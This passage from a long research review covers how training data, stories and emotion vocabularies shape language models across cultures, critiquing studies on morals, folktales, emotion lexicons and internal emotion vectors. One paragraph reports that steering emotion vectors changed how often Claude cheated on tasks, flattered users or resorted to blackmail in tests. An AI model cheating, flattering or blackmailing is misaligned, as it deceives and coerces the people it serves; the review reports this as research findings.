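| Nonfiction and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Fiction was the only addition that lowered the average, but this does not show that novels are bad for models. None of the tests covered creative writing or the ability to follow a plot, and the researchers say future studies should. Fiction also made the model's own writing more varied. The researchers did not train a copy of the base model further on its original material, so they can't say how much of each change came from longer training alone.

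Copyrighted texts made much less difference when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model that had learned mostly from English. Developers who build on a strong model will probably see smaller gains on tests like these. They may still want the books to teach the model things the tests don't measure, such as how Norwegian novelists write about grief.

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus. The larger one, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 79.7% on a grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B. It scored 52.6% on a test of choosing the right one of two endings to a short story, where Gemma scored 59.4% and guessing would score 50%. Other models of its size also did badly, so the low score is better explained by the model's size than by the old books in its training data. Neither test measured knowledge of literature or culture.

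Some researchers train models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how well language models predict writing from before and after their training data ends. Talkie-1930, whose data stops in 1930, needed 41% more information to encode later text than earlier text. Llama 3.1, whose data stops in 2023, needed 42% more. Training on old books therefore doesn't make a model unusually bad at predicting later text, but for Talkie, later text includes almost a century of literature.

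Old texts are more useful for representing the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu et al., 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831–1930. Models with only historical training did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the correct answers. Commercial models were much better at writing their own answers, although none was fully convincing.

### Stories as a source of values

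Developers can also use stories to influence how a model behaves, as Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed in 2016 with a system called Quixote. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) presents Quixote as a response to the lack of a "user manual" for being human. Harrison told the Atlanta radio station WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that people would have to demonstrate a great many behaviours to teach a machine values, whereas stories are plentiful.

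*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes a method in which software combines stories from many online contributors into a "plot graph", a map of the events and their usual order. The system then rewards an artificial agent for acting as people do in the stories. In restaurant stories, for example, customers usually pay before they leave, so an agent that learned from these stories would have a reason not to leave without paying.

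Riedl said at the time that AI could not really understand novels, so Quixote used simple stories with clear right and wrong answers. That limit has largely gone, but the choice of stories still matters. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), Riedl argued that the collected stories of different cultures teach children acceptable behaviour. An agent trained on stories from one group of online contributors learns only that group's idea of what is acceptable.

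*Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022) reviews the method and reports that agents trained this way followed social norms more closely than agents that were not. The 2017 paper says stories may be too vague to teach complicated skills such as driving. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) raises a problem that matters more for literature, which is that stories show bad behaviour as well as good and rarely make their values explicit. Its researchers therefore started with children's stories that teach by example.

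One such source is a long-running American comic about a rude boy and a polite one. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) collects twenty years of the comic and describes such a sharp contrast as a coarse picture of a society's values. A model trained on the corpus would also learn the manners promoted in one American children's magazine.

Readers can learn things from a story that a rule leaves out. The rule "Keep your promises" doesn't help someone decide what to do when keeping a promise to a friend would endanger the friend's child. A story can show why the person made the promise, what changed, who would suffer and how the neighbours judged the decision. But readers have to work out the lesson themselves. In Aesop's fable, the ant works all summer and refuses to feed the hungry grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays, and another that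 people with plenty should share.

### The morals that people and models draw

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, examined such differences using one novel from each of 14 countries. They picked novels whose Wikipedia plot summaries were 300–500 words long in English. The American choice was Robert Heinlein's science-fiction novel *Time for the Stars*, and Egypt was the only African country. They machine-translated each summary into all 14 languages. Three people then wrote a moral for each version, giving 588 in total. They replaced about 12% of the original morals because these morals looked too much like AI writing.

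Seven models wrote morals for the same summaries, and software scored how similar each pair of morals was in meaning.

| Two morals for the same story | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From two people, same language | 0.43 |
| From two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| From a person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| From GPT-4o, different languages | 0.68 |
| From Gemini 2.5 Flash, different languages | 0.57 |

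The morals that the models wrote for stories were similar to those people wrote, but varied much less between languages. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. For a Korean novel about a hen who dreams of flying, GPT-4o wrote about self-sacrifice in Hungarian and Japanese, while a Dutch reader wrote "Fate always finds you."

Wu and Piper call this cultural flattening, but it may instead reflect a lack of individual variety. In their data, people who spoke different languages disagreed only slightly more than people who spoke the same one, so most of the human variety was between individuals. A model answering in 14 languages is also more like one well-read person answering 14 times than 14 different people. Researchers could separate individual from cultural variety by asking a model for several morals in each language, then checking whether its answers differ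 more between languages than within one.

The instructions also differed. People had to write the story's central lesson, while the models had to reflect values that are "important and widely accepted" in the reader's culture. Given that instruction, it is unsurprising that the models favoured common values such as security and kindness over power and pleasure. The results are also inconsistent: according to the main text, two small models varied more between languages than people did, but the detailed results show all seven models varying less.

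For five of the stories, readers chose which of two morals they liked better, making over 2,100 choices in all. They preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison. When both morals came from people, readers slightly preferred those from their own country and language. A developer who trained a model on these choices would reward polished, widely acceptable morals, and could lose unusual interpretations without any reader objecting.

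Models also labelled which of ten basic values each moral expressed. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the model-written ones, while Gemini found none in 4.8% and 0.1%, respectively. Both assigned values to the model-written morals more often, but they disagreed so much about the human ones that the percentages are not reliable. The ten values may also not fit a remark about fate well.

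### New stories from old proverbs

Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026), in *Same Lesson, Different Story*, had four open models write nearly 13,000 short stories from 414 proverbs in 15 languages. In one condition, the models received the original English or Arabic proverb, and in the other, a version in another language. English proverbs were the source of 1,545 of the 1,656 prompts in each condition, so the results are mainly about them.

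The stories usually kept the general lesson but changed the characters and events. One model turned the Arabic saying that the dogs bark but the caravan moves on into a story about a man called Ahmed on a hard desert journey, and the German version into one about a romance writer who keeps working despite distractions. Different models wrote similar stories, with similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.88.

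The researchers then examined 500 pairs of stories from the two conditions. Different characters drove the action in 96% of the pairs, and the balance of power changed in 69%. These figures may overstate the difference between the conditions, because the researchers picked the pairs partly for their differences in characters and roles. The researchers also needed to compare these pairs with pairs of stories that a model wrote from the same prompt, which might have differed just as much.

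Across the wider set of stories, characters who acted had about the same power in both conditions, while characters who were acted on had less when the model worked from a translation. This is better evidence that changing the language affects a story, although the measure of power depends on how closely words resemble terms such as "leader" and "victim". The study had no human-written stories for comparison, and nobody from the cultures concerned judged whether the model's stories seemed authentic.

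As in WISDOM, some of the paired proverbs were poor matches. The study pairs an Arabic saying that a person who doesn't know a falcon will roast it with "You never miss the water till the well runs dry." The falcon saying is about failing to recognise something's value, and the English one is about appreciating it too late. A model that wrote different stories from these two proverbs might have understood both.

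### Which version of a folktale is correct

A folktale has no original text to check against. Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) faced this problem in *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, which tests 31 models on yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles, and people checked them and removed any without a reference to a published work, leaving 809. One question asks on which day the yokai Ippondatara is especially likely to appear (20 December).

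Models trained on a lot of Japanese text generally did better than others with similar general ability in Japanese. The researchers think that continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on a large amount of extra text, matters most, and that ordinary fine-tuning adds little. Their results for one group of models don't fit this explanation well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.6%, and a version with continued pretraining in Japanese and its own fine-tuning scored 51.1%. Further fine-tuning raised that to 53.8%, a larger gain than the first.

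They also tested training on preferences, with mixed results. One model rose from 34.0% to 42.4%, while two others fell to 19.9% and 11.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so those two scores may reflect answers in the wrong form rather than poor knowledge of folklore. The researchers acknowledge that they mostly compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides their training on Japanese.

A model that scored about 62% overall got only 40% of the questions about Okinawa right. A gap is plausible because Okinawa was once a separate kingdom with its own traditions, but 15 questions are too few to confirm it. Anyone concerned about Okinawan folklore would need to write many more, preferably with people who grew up hearing the stories.

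The references show whose accounts define yokai. The most frequently cited authors include the writers Kenji Murakami and Katsumi Tada, the manga artist Shigeru Mizuki and the folklorist Kunio Yanagita. Tsutsumi and Jinnai accept that folktales vary but argue that a question about what the documents record can have one right answer. This is fair for a test of published folklore, but a grandmother who answered with her village's version of a story could be marked wrong. Much of the published record is also missing from digital sources. Japan's National Diet Library has about 5,590 digital records about yokai and 10,800 books and articles that are not available digitally.

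### Choosing through experts, readers or a community

If a developer wanted to add Ghanaian literature to a model's training data, literary scholars would probably suggest novelists and playwrights who wrote in English, such as Ayi Kwei Armah and Ama Ata Aidoo. Scholars can explain why a work matters and put it in context, and they may include a good book that sold badly. But a canon tends to leave out romances, religious pamphlets, songs and stories in languages that few critics read. A collection that serves scholars can also favor the subjects they study. At Harvard, for example, law takes up 13% of the volumes.

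Sales and library loans would give a better idea of what people read. A selection based on them might include thrillers, school set texts and foreign bestsellers, all of which can shape how Ghanaians tell stories. It would leave out oral storytelling and people who rarely buy or borrow books, and it would favor books that publishers advertised or schools required. A complete national collection like Norway's doesn't show what people read, because it includes one copy of each book, whether it was a bestseller or a forgotten novel.

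A community could also make its own selection. People in Kumasi could choose which Anansi stories to include, tell them in Akan and explain on what occasions they tell them. But respected elders may prefer stories that show the community at its best, while migrants, religious minorities and teenagers may not get a say. A community may hold back stories it doesn't want outsiders to have.

For folktales, the community's selection seems the best place to start, because the people who tell a story know which versions are in use. For novels, it is better to start with a sample of what people read, and experts can then add important works that it misses. In both cases, the developer should ask people who weren't involved in the selection what is missing, since a Ghanaian teenager, for example, might notice that the collection contains nothing funny.

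### Whether a selection freezes a living culture

The objection that any selection freezes a living culture is reasonable, and the history of yokai partly supports it. In 1776, the artist Sekien Toriyama drew each creature separately with its own features, and many descriptions still follow his pictures. A record can therefore influence what later generations think the tradition is.

But records also helped this tradition change. The Meiji government suppressed rural beliefs as it modernised Japan. Yokai became popular again after the Second World War, largely through Mizuki, who studied old prints and folktales and used them in new manga. Later artists have continued to adapt yokai. Sekien's pictures influenced the tradition without stopping it from changing, because people remained free to draw and tell their own versions.

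If millions of people ask an AI system for a story and get much the same version, the system could have a stronger effect than a book. The similarities that Wu and Piper found make this a real concern, although none of these studies measured whether people had changed how they tell stories. The risk is greatest when a developer trains or tests a model on one "correct" version.

If developers select nothing, the problem remains, because the model still learns from whatever others have already digitised, much of it from the nineteenth century. As with proverbs, it is better to keep the variants, record where each came from, and add new ones regularly. The model can then offer the version from Kumasi as one of several and ask how the user's family tells it.

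## Choosing a vocabulary of emotions

People who label feelings for a dataset usually have to choose from a list of words that someone else wrote. Suppose a mother writes online that her daughter has left for university, and that she is proud but the house is very quiet. With a list of six emotions, an annotator would probably choose "sadness" and perhaps "joy". A list of 27 might include "pride". A Portuguese speaker might want *saudade*, the feeling of missing someone who is away, but few lists include it.

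The list of emotion words determines which feelings the software can report and which ones it will merge. Short lists require less data, because a model needs many examples of each label, and they make it easier to compare languages. Long lists keep more distinctions but leave some labels with very few examples. Any list also needs a rule for feelings that aren't on it.

### Where the common lists come from

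Most short lists of emotions contain happiness or joy, anger, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. They follow the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that people everywhere share these emotions and recognise them in one another's faces. Robert Plutchik, another American psychologist, listed eight, including trust and anticipation. He compared them to primary colours that can be mixed and can vary in strength. In his scheme, rage is a stronger form of anger and annoyance a weaker one.

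A list of emotion words can easily change meaning in translation. *Investigating the structure of emotions by analyzing similarity and association* (2026) gives Japanese translations for 48 of Plutchik's words. It translates "aggressiveness" as *sekkyokusei*, which usually means a willingness to take the initiative and is often a compliment.

Later researchers produced longer lists by analysing large amounts of data. *Do you know "saudade"?* (Cortiz and Boggio, 2022) describes work that found more than 25 kinds of emotion with no sharp boundaries between them. GoEmotions, a popular English dataset, has 27 emotion categories. Practical concerns can also shape a list. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 26 categories and left out sexual desire, in case it led a model to produce sensitive content.

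Statistics can help researchers choose how many emotion categories to use, but can't settle the number. In *User Guide for KOTE*, Jeon, Lee and Kim (2022) tried to work out how many emotions Korean distinguishes. They used a program that represents words as points and places words with similar usage close together, then sorted 1,787 Korean emotion words into groups using thousands of different settings. The most likely number of groups was 30. The researchers thought this was too few, so they took the next most likely number, 136, and kept the 43 emotions they could clearly interpret. The words reflect Korean usage, but the number 43 depends on the researchers' judgement.

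### What emotion words refer to

According to basic emotions theory, all humans share a small number of evolved emotions, and languages have words for them much as they have words for colours. Cultures can still differ in what makes people angry and how openly they show it. According to constructionist theory, the body supplies only simple signals, such as feeling good or bad and being calm or agitated. People interpret these signals using concepts they have learned, so someone with a racing heart before a speech might be frightened in one setting and excited in another. In appraisal theories, which fall somewhere between these two, an emotion depends on how someone evaluates a situation, and culture influences the evaluation.

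Evidence on whether people from different cultures read emotions in faces the same way is mixed. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts et al., 2019) mentions an early study in which people from a remote part of Papua New Guinea matched posed expressions to emotional situations about as well as North Americans did. But studies that make people choose from fixed options tend to find agreement between cultures, while those with fewer constraints find more variation. This matters when designing a label set, because limiting annotators to six words will make them appear to agree that there are six emotions.

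The Polish-born linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that psychologists who use English words such as "anger" and "disgust" as names for human universals are treating the categories of one language as neutral. Polish has no exact equivalent of "disgust", so she asks whether Polish-speaking psychologists would have included it in a list of universal emotions. She proposes describing emotions with very simple concepts, such as "feel", "want", "good" and "bad", which she believes every language can express.

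A defender of basic emotions can fairly reply that Poles recoil from rotten meat whatever they call the feeling, since a missing word doesn't prove a missing emotion. But this doesn't answer Wierzbicka's point about labels, because annotators work with words, and two annotators with the same feelings can still sort texts differently if their words differ in meaning. Her solution depends on the claim that the simple concepts are universal, which some linguists doubt.

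A developer can build a dataset without settling this dispute. In *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons*, Mohammad (2022) argues that categories such as joy and guilt are reasonable to use because people talk about their feelings that way. He advises against calling any of them "basic" unless one believes the theory of basic emotions, several parts of which are now in doubt. He also warns that such labels record what a writer seems to convey and can't establish what the writer feels.

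### Shared words in 2,474 languages

Jackson and colleagues looked for differences in meaning by finding cases in which a language has one word for two concepts, rather than by asking people to label faces. Languages often share a word this way when speakers see the two concepts as similar. Persian uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

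Jackson and colleagues collected such cases from 2,474 languages in 20 families, for 24 emotion concepts. For each family, they drew a network that linked two concepts more strongly when more languages used the same word for both. Software then divided each network into clusters of closely linked concepts. They compared the clusters from different families using a score that is 1 if the clusters are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than expected by chance.

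Emotions scored 0.09 on average, compared with 0.35 for colours. Networks with few links can produce misleadingly low scores, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the more reliable matches. The scores rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours, so emotion words still varied more. In the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, anxiety was close to fear, but in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese and Khmer, it was closer to grief and regret. Families that were near each other had slightly more similar clusters, which suggests that people inherit or borrow some of these connections.

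The researchers also found a common structure. They had 200 people rate the concepts on six dimensions, then tested how well each dimension predicted the clusters. Pleasantness (often called valence) was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could test, and activation (how worked up a person is) was the best in the other six. Dominance, certainty and sociability were much weaker predictors.

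This test probably made pleasantness and activation look more important than they are, because it measured how well each dimension separated the emotion clusters from neutral words such as "ordinary" and "indifferent". Emotion words are almost bound to differ from neutral ones in those two respects. A more convincing finding is that pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom shared a cluster, although some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love. The method also starts from 24 concepts with English names, so it can't be used to find an emotion outside that list, though it can show that languages connect "anger" to different things.

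Dictionary translations do not guarantee that two emotion labels mean the same thing. *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (2025) compared how people in the United States, Brazil and South Korea described music. The English and Korean words for "sad" matched well, with a correlation of 0.73, but roughly half of the 50 terms were used differently from their dictionary translations.

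### How English categories reach other languages

The NRC Emotion Lexicon applies one set of English emotion categories to many languages. Mohammad and Turney (2011) paid online workers to say which of eight emotions they associated with each of about 14,000 English words. The eight emotions are Plutchik's (Mohammad, 2026). The lexicon's creators then used Google Translate to produce versions in 108 languages. They justify this by saying that most emotional associations are stable across languages, but warn that some translations may be wrong or may just be the English word in another script.

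Checking the translations solves only part of the problem. The *LiLaH Emotion Lexicon* includes Croatian, Dutch and Slovene versions corrected by hand, but even a perfect translation of "funeral" can still be labelled with the wrong emotions. A Ghanaian funeral may include music, dancing and hundreds of guests, so Ghanaians might associate the word with more than sadness.

Some evidence also supports transferring lexicons between languages. *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (Buechel, 2020) describes a method that starts from a lexicon in one language and generates large ones in others. In the 12 languages with human ratings, the results were about as good as those of methods that work within a single language. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) criticises this approach for assuming that a word and its translation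 have the same emotional meaning. Both papers could be right, because a lexicon that is accurate for thousands of ordinary words like "hospital" and "birthday" may still be wrong about a few dozen words for feelings, with little effect on its average score.

Researchers still use the translated lexicon. In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026) used it to compare Italian science-fiction stories with machine translations into English, and found more emotion words in the English. Some of that difference may come from the lexicon, which was built for English and machine-translated into Italian, so it could easily miss Italian emotion words. The researchers also measured emotion in two other ways, and whether it rose or fell in translation depended on the method. For a separate analysis of a Margaret Atwood novel, they used a lexicon that began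 with Italians naming five words for each emotion, though the eight emotions were again Plutchik's.

Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, took more care over the texts. They collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. Many of these languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Emakhuwa and Tatar, had few or no emotion datasets. Fluent speakers labelled the texts. They could choose several emotions for each one, and they rated the strength of each emotion from 0 to 3. However, every language started with the same six categories: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Disgust was dropped in English and surprise in Afrikaans because there were too few examples.

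Annotators were instructed to choose "neutral" if a text had no emotion, but the final neutral category includes anything that didn't fit the six emotions. A text full of pride or saudade could end up there. In KOTE, by contrast, if a comment had an emotion that wasn't on the Korean list, raters had to choose something plausible from the list instead of "no emotion". Neither dataset shows which feelings in the texts its list failed to cover.

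A shared label set also tempts people to compare nations, but differences between the texts can make such comparisons meaningless. *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages* (Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues, 2025) analysed BRIGHTER and related datasets and found that 72.3% of the isiZulu texts were neutral, compared with 24.6% of the isiXhosa texts, although the languages are closely related and the texts came from the same kinds of source. The isiXhosa texts were 66.2% positive, about four times the isiZulu share, but this doesn't show that Xhosa speakers are more cheerful than Zulu speakers. Ahmad and colleagues call for further investigation, and they suspect that news headlines explain many of the neutral labels in other languages.

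The texts had varied origins. Annotators made up sentences for the Hindi and Marathi sets, ChatGPT generated a few hundred more, and the Algerian Arabic set is a translation of a French-language novel by the Algerian writer Mohammed Dib. The Emakhuwa texts are translations from Mozambican Portuguese, and the two sets have almost identical shares of positive, negative and neutral items. The labels seem to have been carried over from the Portuguese. If so, comparing the two sets can't reveal differences in how Emakhuwa and Portuguese speakers interpret emotion.

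Ahmad and colleagues also found that anger and disgust often occurred together across the 15 languages, and suggested that this reflects a universal psychological connection. It could also be a result of the label set, since an annotator who wanted a word for moral outrage or contempt, and didn't have one, might well have ticked both "anger" and "disgust".

Test makers have the same difficulty. *CULEMO* (2025) has models answer as residents of six countries, including Ethiopia, India and Mexico, and limits the answers to anger, fear, sadness, joy, guilt and neutral. A model that correctly predicted shame would have to answer "guilt" or "sadness", and might lose a mark for choosing the wrong substitute.

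### Whether models impose English meanings

A multilingual model learns many languages at once, mostly from English text, so its English emotion words could influence how it represents emotion words in other languages. Havaldar and colleagues were among the first to test this. Each model represents phrases in its own space of numbers, which cannot be compared directly with another model's, so the researchers compared the distances between phrases within each model. If joy is close to happiness and far from anger in one model, the same should be true in a similar model, even if all its distances are twice as large.

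They took a list of 271 English emotion words, put each into the phrases "I feel…" and "I am…", and machine-translated the phrases into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They measured each emotion's distance from all the others, then calculated how strongly the distances in English correlated with those in each other language. They did this with a separate model for each language, and again with XLM-RoBERTa, a single model that covers all four.

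| Similarity to English | Separate models | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training pulls other languages towards English. The rise in similarity is striking, but the low scores for separate models are hard to interpret. When the researchers compared two models on the *same* Spanish phrases, the similarity was only 0.32, so a score of 0.22 between Spanish and English may mostly reflect differences between models. A fairer baseline would compare several models of each language. The researchers also translated the phrases from an English list, which excluded any Japanese emotion without an English name.

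Their other tests were less conclusive. They expected the models to treat pride as more positive and more intense in English than in Japanese, because Japanese culture tends to discourage displays of pride. They also expected the models to treat shame as more negative in English. The differences in positivity were small but in the expected direction, and the difference in intensity didn't appear. In another example, GPT-4 answered in Japanese that confronting a friend at home would be fun. But the Japanese question used *taiketsu*, which can also mean a contest, so the model may have interpreted it as being about a video game. All these models are now long out of date, and the work is mainly useful for its method.

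Wu and colleagues found much more similarity between English and Chinese. They studied two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. For each of 26 emotions, they took words that English or Chinese speakers associate with it and recorded which features those words triggered. Pleasantness and activation were important to the structure of emotions in both languages. The researchers used the emotion labels to produce their map of this structure, so its neat clusters are partly a result of the method.

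Wu and colleagues' test against human ratings is better evidence. They used the features to predict how people had rated 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words for pleasantness and activation. Features shared by the two languages worked about as well as the full set. Predictions also worked across languages, for example from English ratings to Chinese ones, though less well than within a language. This suggests that the similarity is not just an artifact of the models. But pleasantness and activation are the two dimensions that Jackson and colleagues found most widely shared, so the test doesn't show that the models represent finer distinctions between Chinese emotion words.

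More recent results point in different directions:

- In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers extracted the internal pattern that a model uses to detect emotions from examples in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. The patterns were nearly identical, with similarities of 0.94–0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85–0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. They may represent the task of detecting emotions more than the emotions themselves, which would make them similar in any language.
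- *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) looked for the direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions. The similarity was 0.47 between English and Spanish but only 0.16 between English and French, which is surprising for such close languages. The method used stories about only nine emotions, so the low figure may be partly noise.

A model can also represent emotion words well and still be wrong about when people express those feelings. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with a survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. The survey distinguished "engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, which bring people closer, from "disengaging" ones, such as pride and anger, which assert the individual. Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly, and European Americans disengaging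 ones.

All six models rated engaging emotions higher for both groups, so they were wrong about European Americans, who are very well represented in training data. This may be because developers train assistants to be friendly, and the models make the people they imitate friendly too. For the Latin American respondents, asking in English instead of Spanish generally brought the results closer to the survey. One table in the paper classifies anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, the reverse of the text. If the analysis followed the table, Bhattacharyya and colleagues would need to recalculate the results for negative emotions.

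### Building emotion vectors from 171 words

A list of emotion words can also determine what researchers look for inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 171 words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". Where they introduce the list, they say only that they "generated" it and that the words are diverse, without attributing it to Ekman, Plutchik or any other source.

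Claude wrote the material as well. For each word, it produced 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character felt that emotion, or about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each story, starting from the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

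*vector for "guilty" = average activity in the "guilty" stories − average activity across all 171 emotions*

The researchers then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. Because they had subtracted the overall average from each vector, each one depends slightly on the whole list of words. If they had added 50 words for kinds of shame, the average would have moved towards shame, and every vector would have changed a little.

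The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotion words. For example, the one for "terrified" became more active when a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, even though the user said they felt great. Across the 45 words that were also in an earlier human study, the main pattern of variation among the vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (0.81), and another pattern correlated with ratings of intensity (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues say this structure isn't surprising, since a much simpler language program might well find it too.

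More importantly, the vectors affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened "blissful" while the model considered an activity, its preference for that activity rose by 212 points on a chess-style rating scale. Strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303 points. Emotion vectors also influenced how often the model cheated on tasks, flattered users or resorted to blackmail in tests. The researchers stress that these results do not imply that the model feels anything.

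If a developer used such vectors to monitor a model, the choice of words would therefore affect safety. The stories define each emotion as Claude imagines it, and the researchers checked a sample of ten stories for each of 30 emotions for the intended emotion. That check doesn't establish whether a reader in Osaka or Kumasi would agree that a story about "shame" showed shame. The researchers also tested the vectors with English prompts. The "surprised" vector made the model more likely to produce a Chinese character for shaking or shock, which suggests that the vectors may carry over to other languages, but a single character is very weak evidence.

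*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several languages. Two models wrote over two million stories in English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German, covering 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts such as compassion and cruelty. Vectors built from four of the languages separated the opposing stories in the fifth almost perfectly. But the same models had written the stories in every language from the same one-sentence descriptions. The result therefore shows that the models are consistent across languages, but it can't show that Russian speakers understand compassion as the stories do.

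Scherbakov and colleagues also point out that a concept's vector depends on which opposite it is compared with. For instance, contrasting pride with shame would probably produce a different vector than contrasting it with humility. Many English speakers would consider pride better than shame but worse than humility.

Drawing emotion words from several languages can help. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used word lists to find a direction inside each model that makes its writing more positive or negative. In Gemma 3, a direction from a multilingual list consistently worked better than one from an English-only list in languages with less training data. In Icelandic, for example, the English-only direction succeeded 62.3% of the time, and the multilingual one did better. The study tested only positive and negative tone, but its results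 are a practical reason not to build an emotion vocabulary entirely from English.

### What to do with a word like saudade

Developers first need to find the emotion words that have no equivalent in another language. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) define a lexical gap as a concept that has a single word in one language but not in another, even if a phrase can express it. They used bilingual models to find the closest English word to each Korean emotion adjective, and vice versa. Words without an equivalent were usually less similar to their closest match.

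The method detected 18 of 19 Korean words that lack an English equivalent, and 26 of 27 English words that lack a Korean one. Its overall accuracy was more modest. It would rate a Korean word with no equivalent as more likely to lack one than an ordinary word about 81% of the time, so it must also wrongly flag a fair number of ordinary words. It is useful for producing a shortlist for bilingual speakers to check. The 27 English words show that English emotion words can be just as peculiar to their language as Korean ones.

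*Saudade* is a good word for comparing the options. Cortiz and Boggio define it as deep sadness and melancholy caused by someone's absence. This definition is a little gloomy for everyday use, because Portuguese speakers also say they have *saudades* of someone where an English speaker would say "I miss you", and they may enjoy the memory as well.

The simplest option is to borrow the word as a label. When a Brazilian team adapted GoEmotions to Portuguese, reviewers from psychology, linguistics and other fields examined each category instead of only translating it. They added *saudade* and *inveja* (envy), and replaced the literal translation of "caring" with *compaixão*, which they considered broader. This works well if the annotators speak Portuguese. A Danish annotator will have to look up *saudade*, and may apply it only to texts on stereotypical subjects, such as Lisbon or sad songs.

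A paraphrase in simple concepts tells the Danish annotator what to look for. In Wierzbicka's style, it might read:

> This person thinks about someone: "I was with this someone before. I felt something good then. This someone is not with me now. I want to be with this someone." Because of this, this person feels something bad. This person can feel something good at the same time.

Portuguese speakers can check this line by line, and someone who thinks saudade can be for a place or a time could ask for a change. The mother's comment about the quiet house might fit, but her daughter left only that morning, so people may disagree about whether it is saudade yet. But writing and translating 171 such paraphrases would take a long time, and annotators would soon tire of reading them.

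Ratings of pleasantness and activation are much quicker, and Jackson and colleagues' findings suggest that they are among the safer measures to compare across languages. But they leave out what the feeling is about, so saudade and boredom could both be rated slightly unpleasant and low in energy. Averaging can also hide mixed feelings. If half the raters give saudade +2 for the happy memory and half give it −2 for the absence, its average is zero, the same as for a neutral word.

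Ratings would work even less well for *amae*, a Japanese word for relying on another person's affection and indulgence. An adult might show it by asking a close friend to do something the adult could easily do alone. This can be pleasant for the adult and tiresome for the friend, so a single pleasantness score would need to specify whose feelings it describes.

The most thorough option is to build the list locally, as Jeon and colleagues did for Korean. One of their 43 labels translates as "preposterous", which few English lists would include. Four of five raters chose it for a comment about a cat that made a fuss to avoid a bath. A model trained on their 50,000 Korean comments had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.41 for an existing model trained on a machine translation of GoEmotions. The two models learned from different texts as well as different labels, so this doesn't prove that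 the Korean categories caused the improvement, but it shows that a local list of this size is workable. The main disadvantage is that researchers can't directly compare its results with those from a Portuguese or Akan list.

For most projects, a local list with a few additions seems best. Annotators can use the words they know, and ratings of pleasantness and activation allow rough comparisons with other languages. Only the words that bilingual speakers can't match need paraphrases, which keeps the work manageable. A borrowed label can name such a category if the paraphrase comes with it.

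A developer working in Akan could begin by asking people of different ages to describe recent occasions when they had a strong feeling, and what they called it. Translating an English list would be faster but would tend to miss words that English lacks. The annotation form should have separate boxes for "no emotion" and "an emotion that isn't listed", with space to write the missing word. If many annotators write in the same word, the developer should add it to the list.

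## Choosing annotators and keeping their disagreements

Once a developer has a list of emotion words, people must label text with it, and their backgrounds affect the labels they choose. An American will probably label "hell yeah my brother" as enthusiasm, while someone who takes swearing as a sign of bad temper may label it as annoyance. A model trained on the second person's labels will learn to classify the phrase as annoyance.

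### Who labelled GoEmotions

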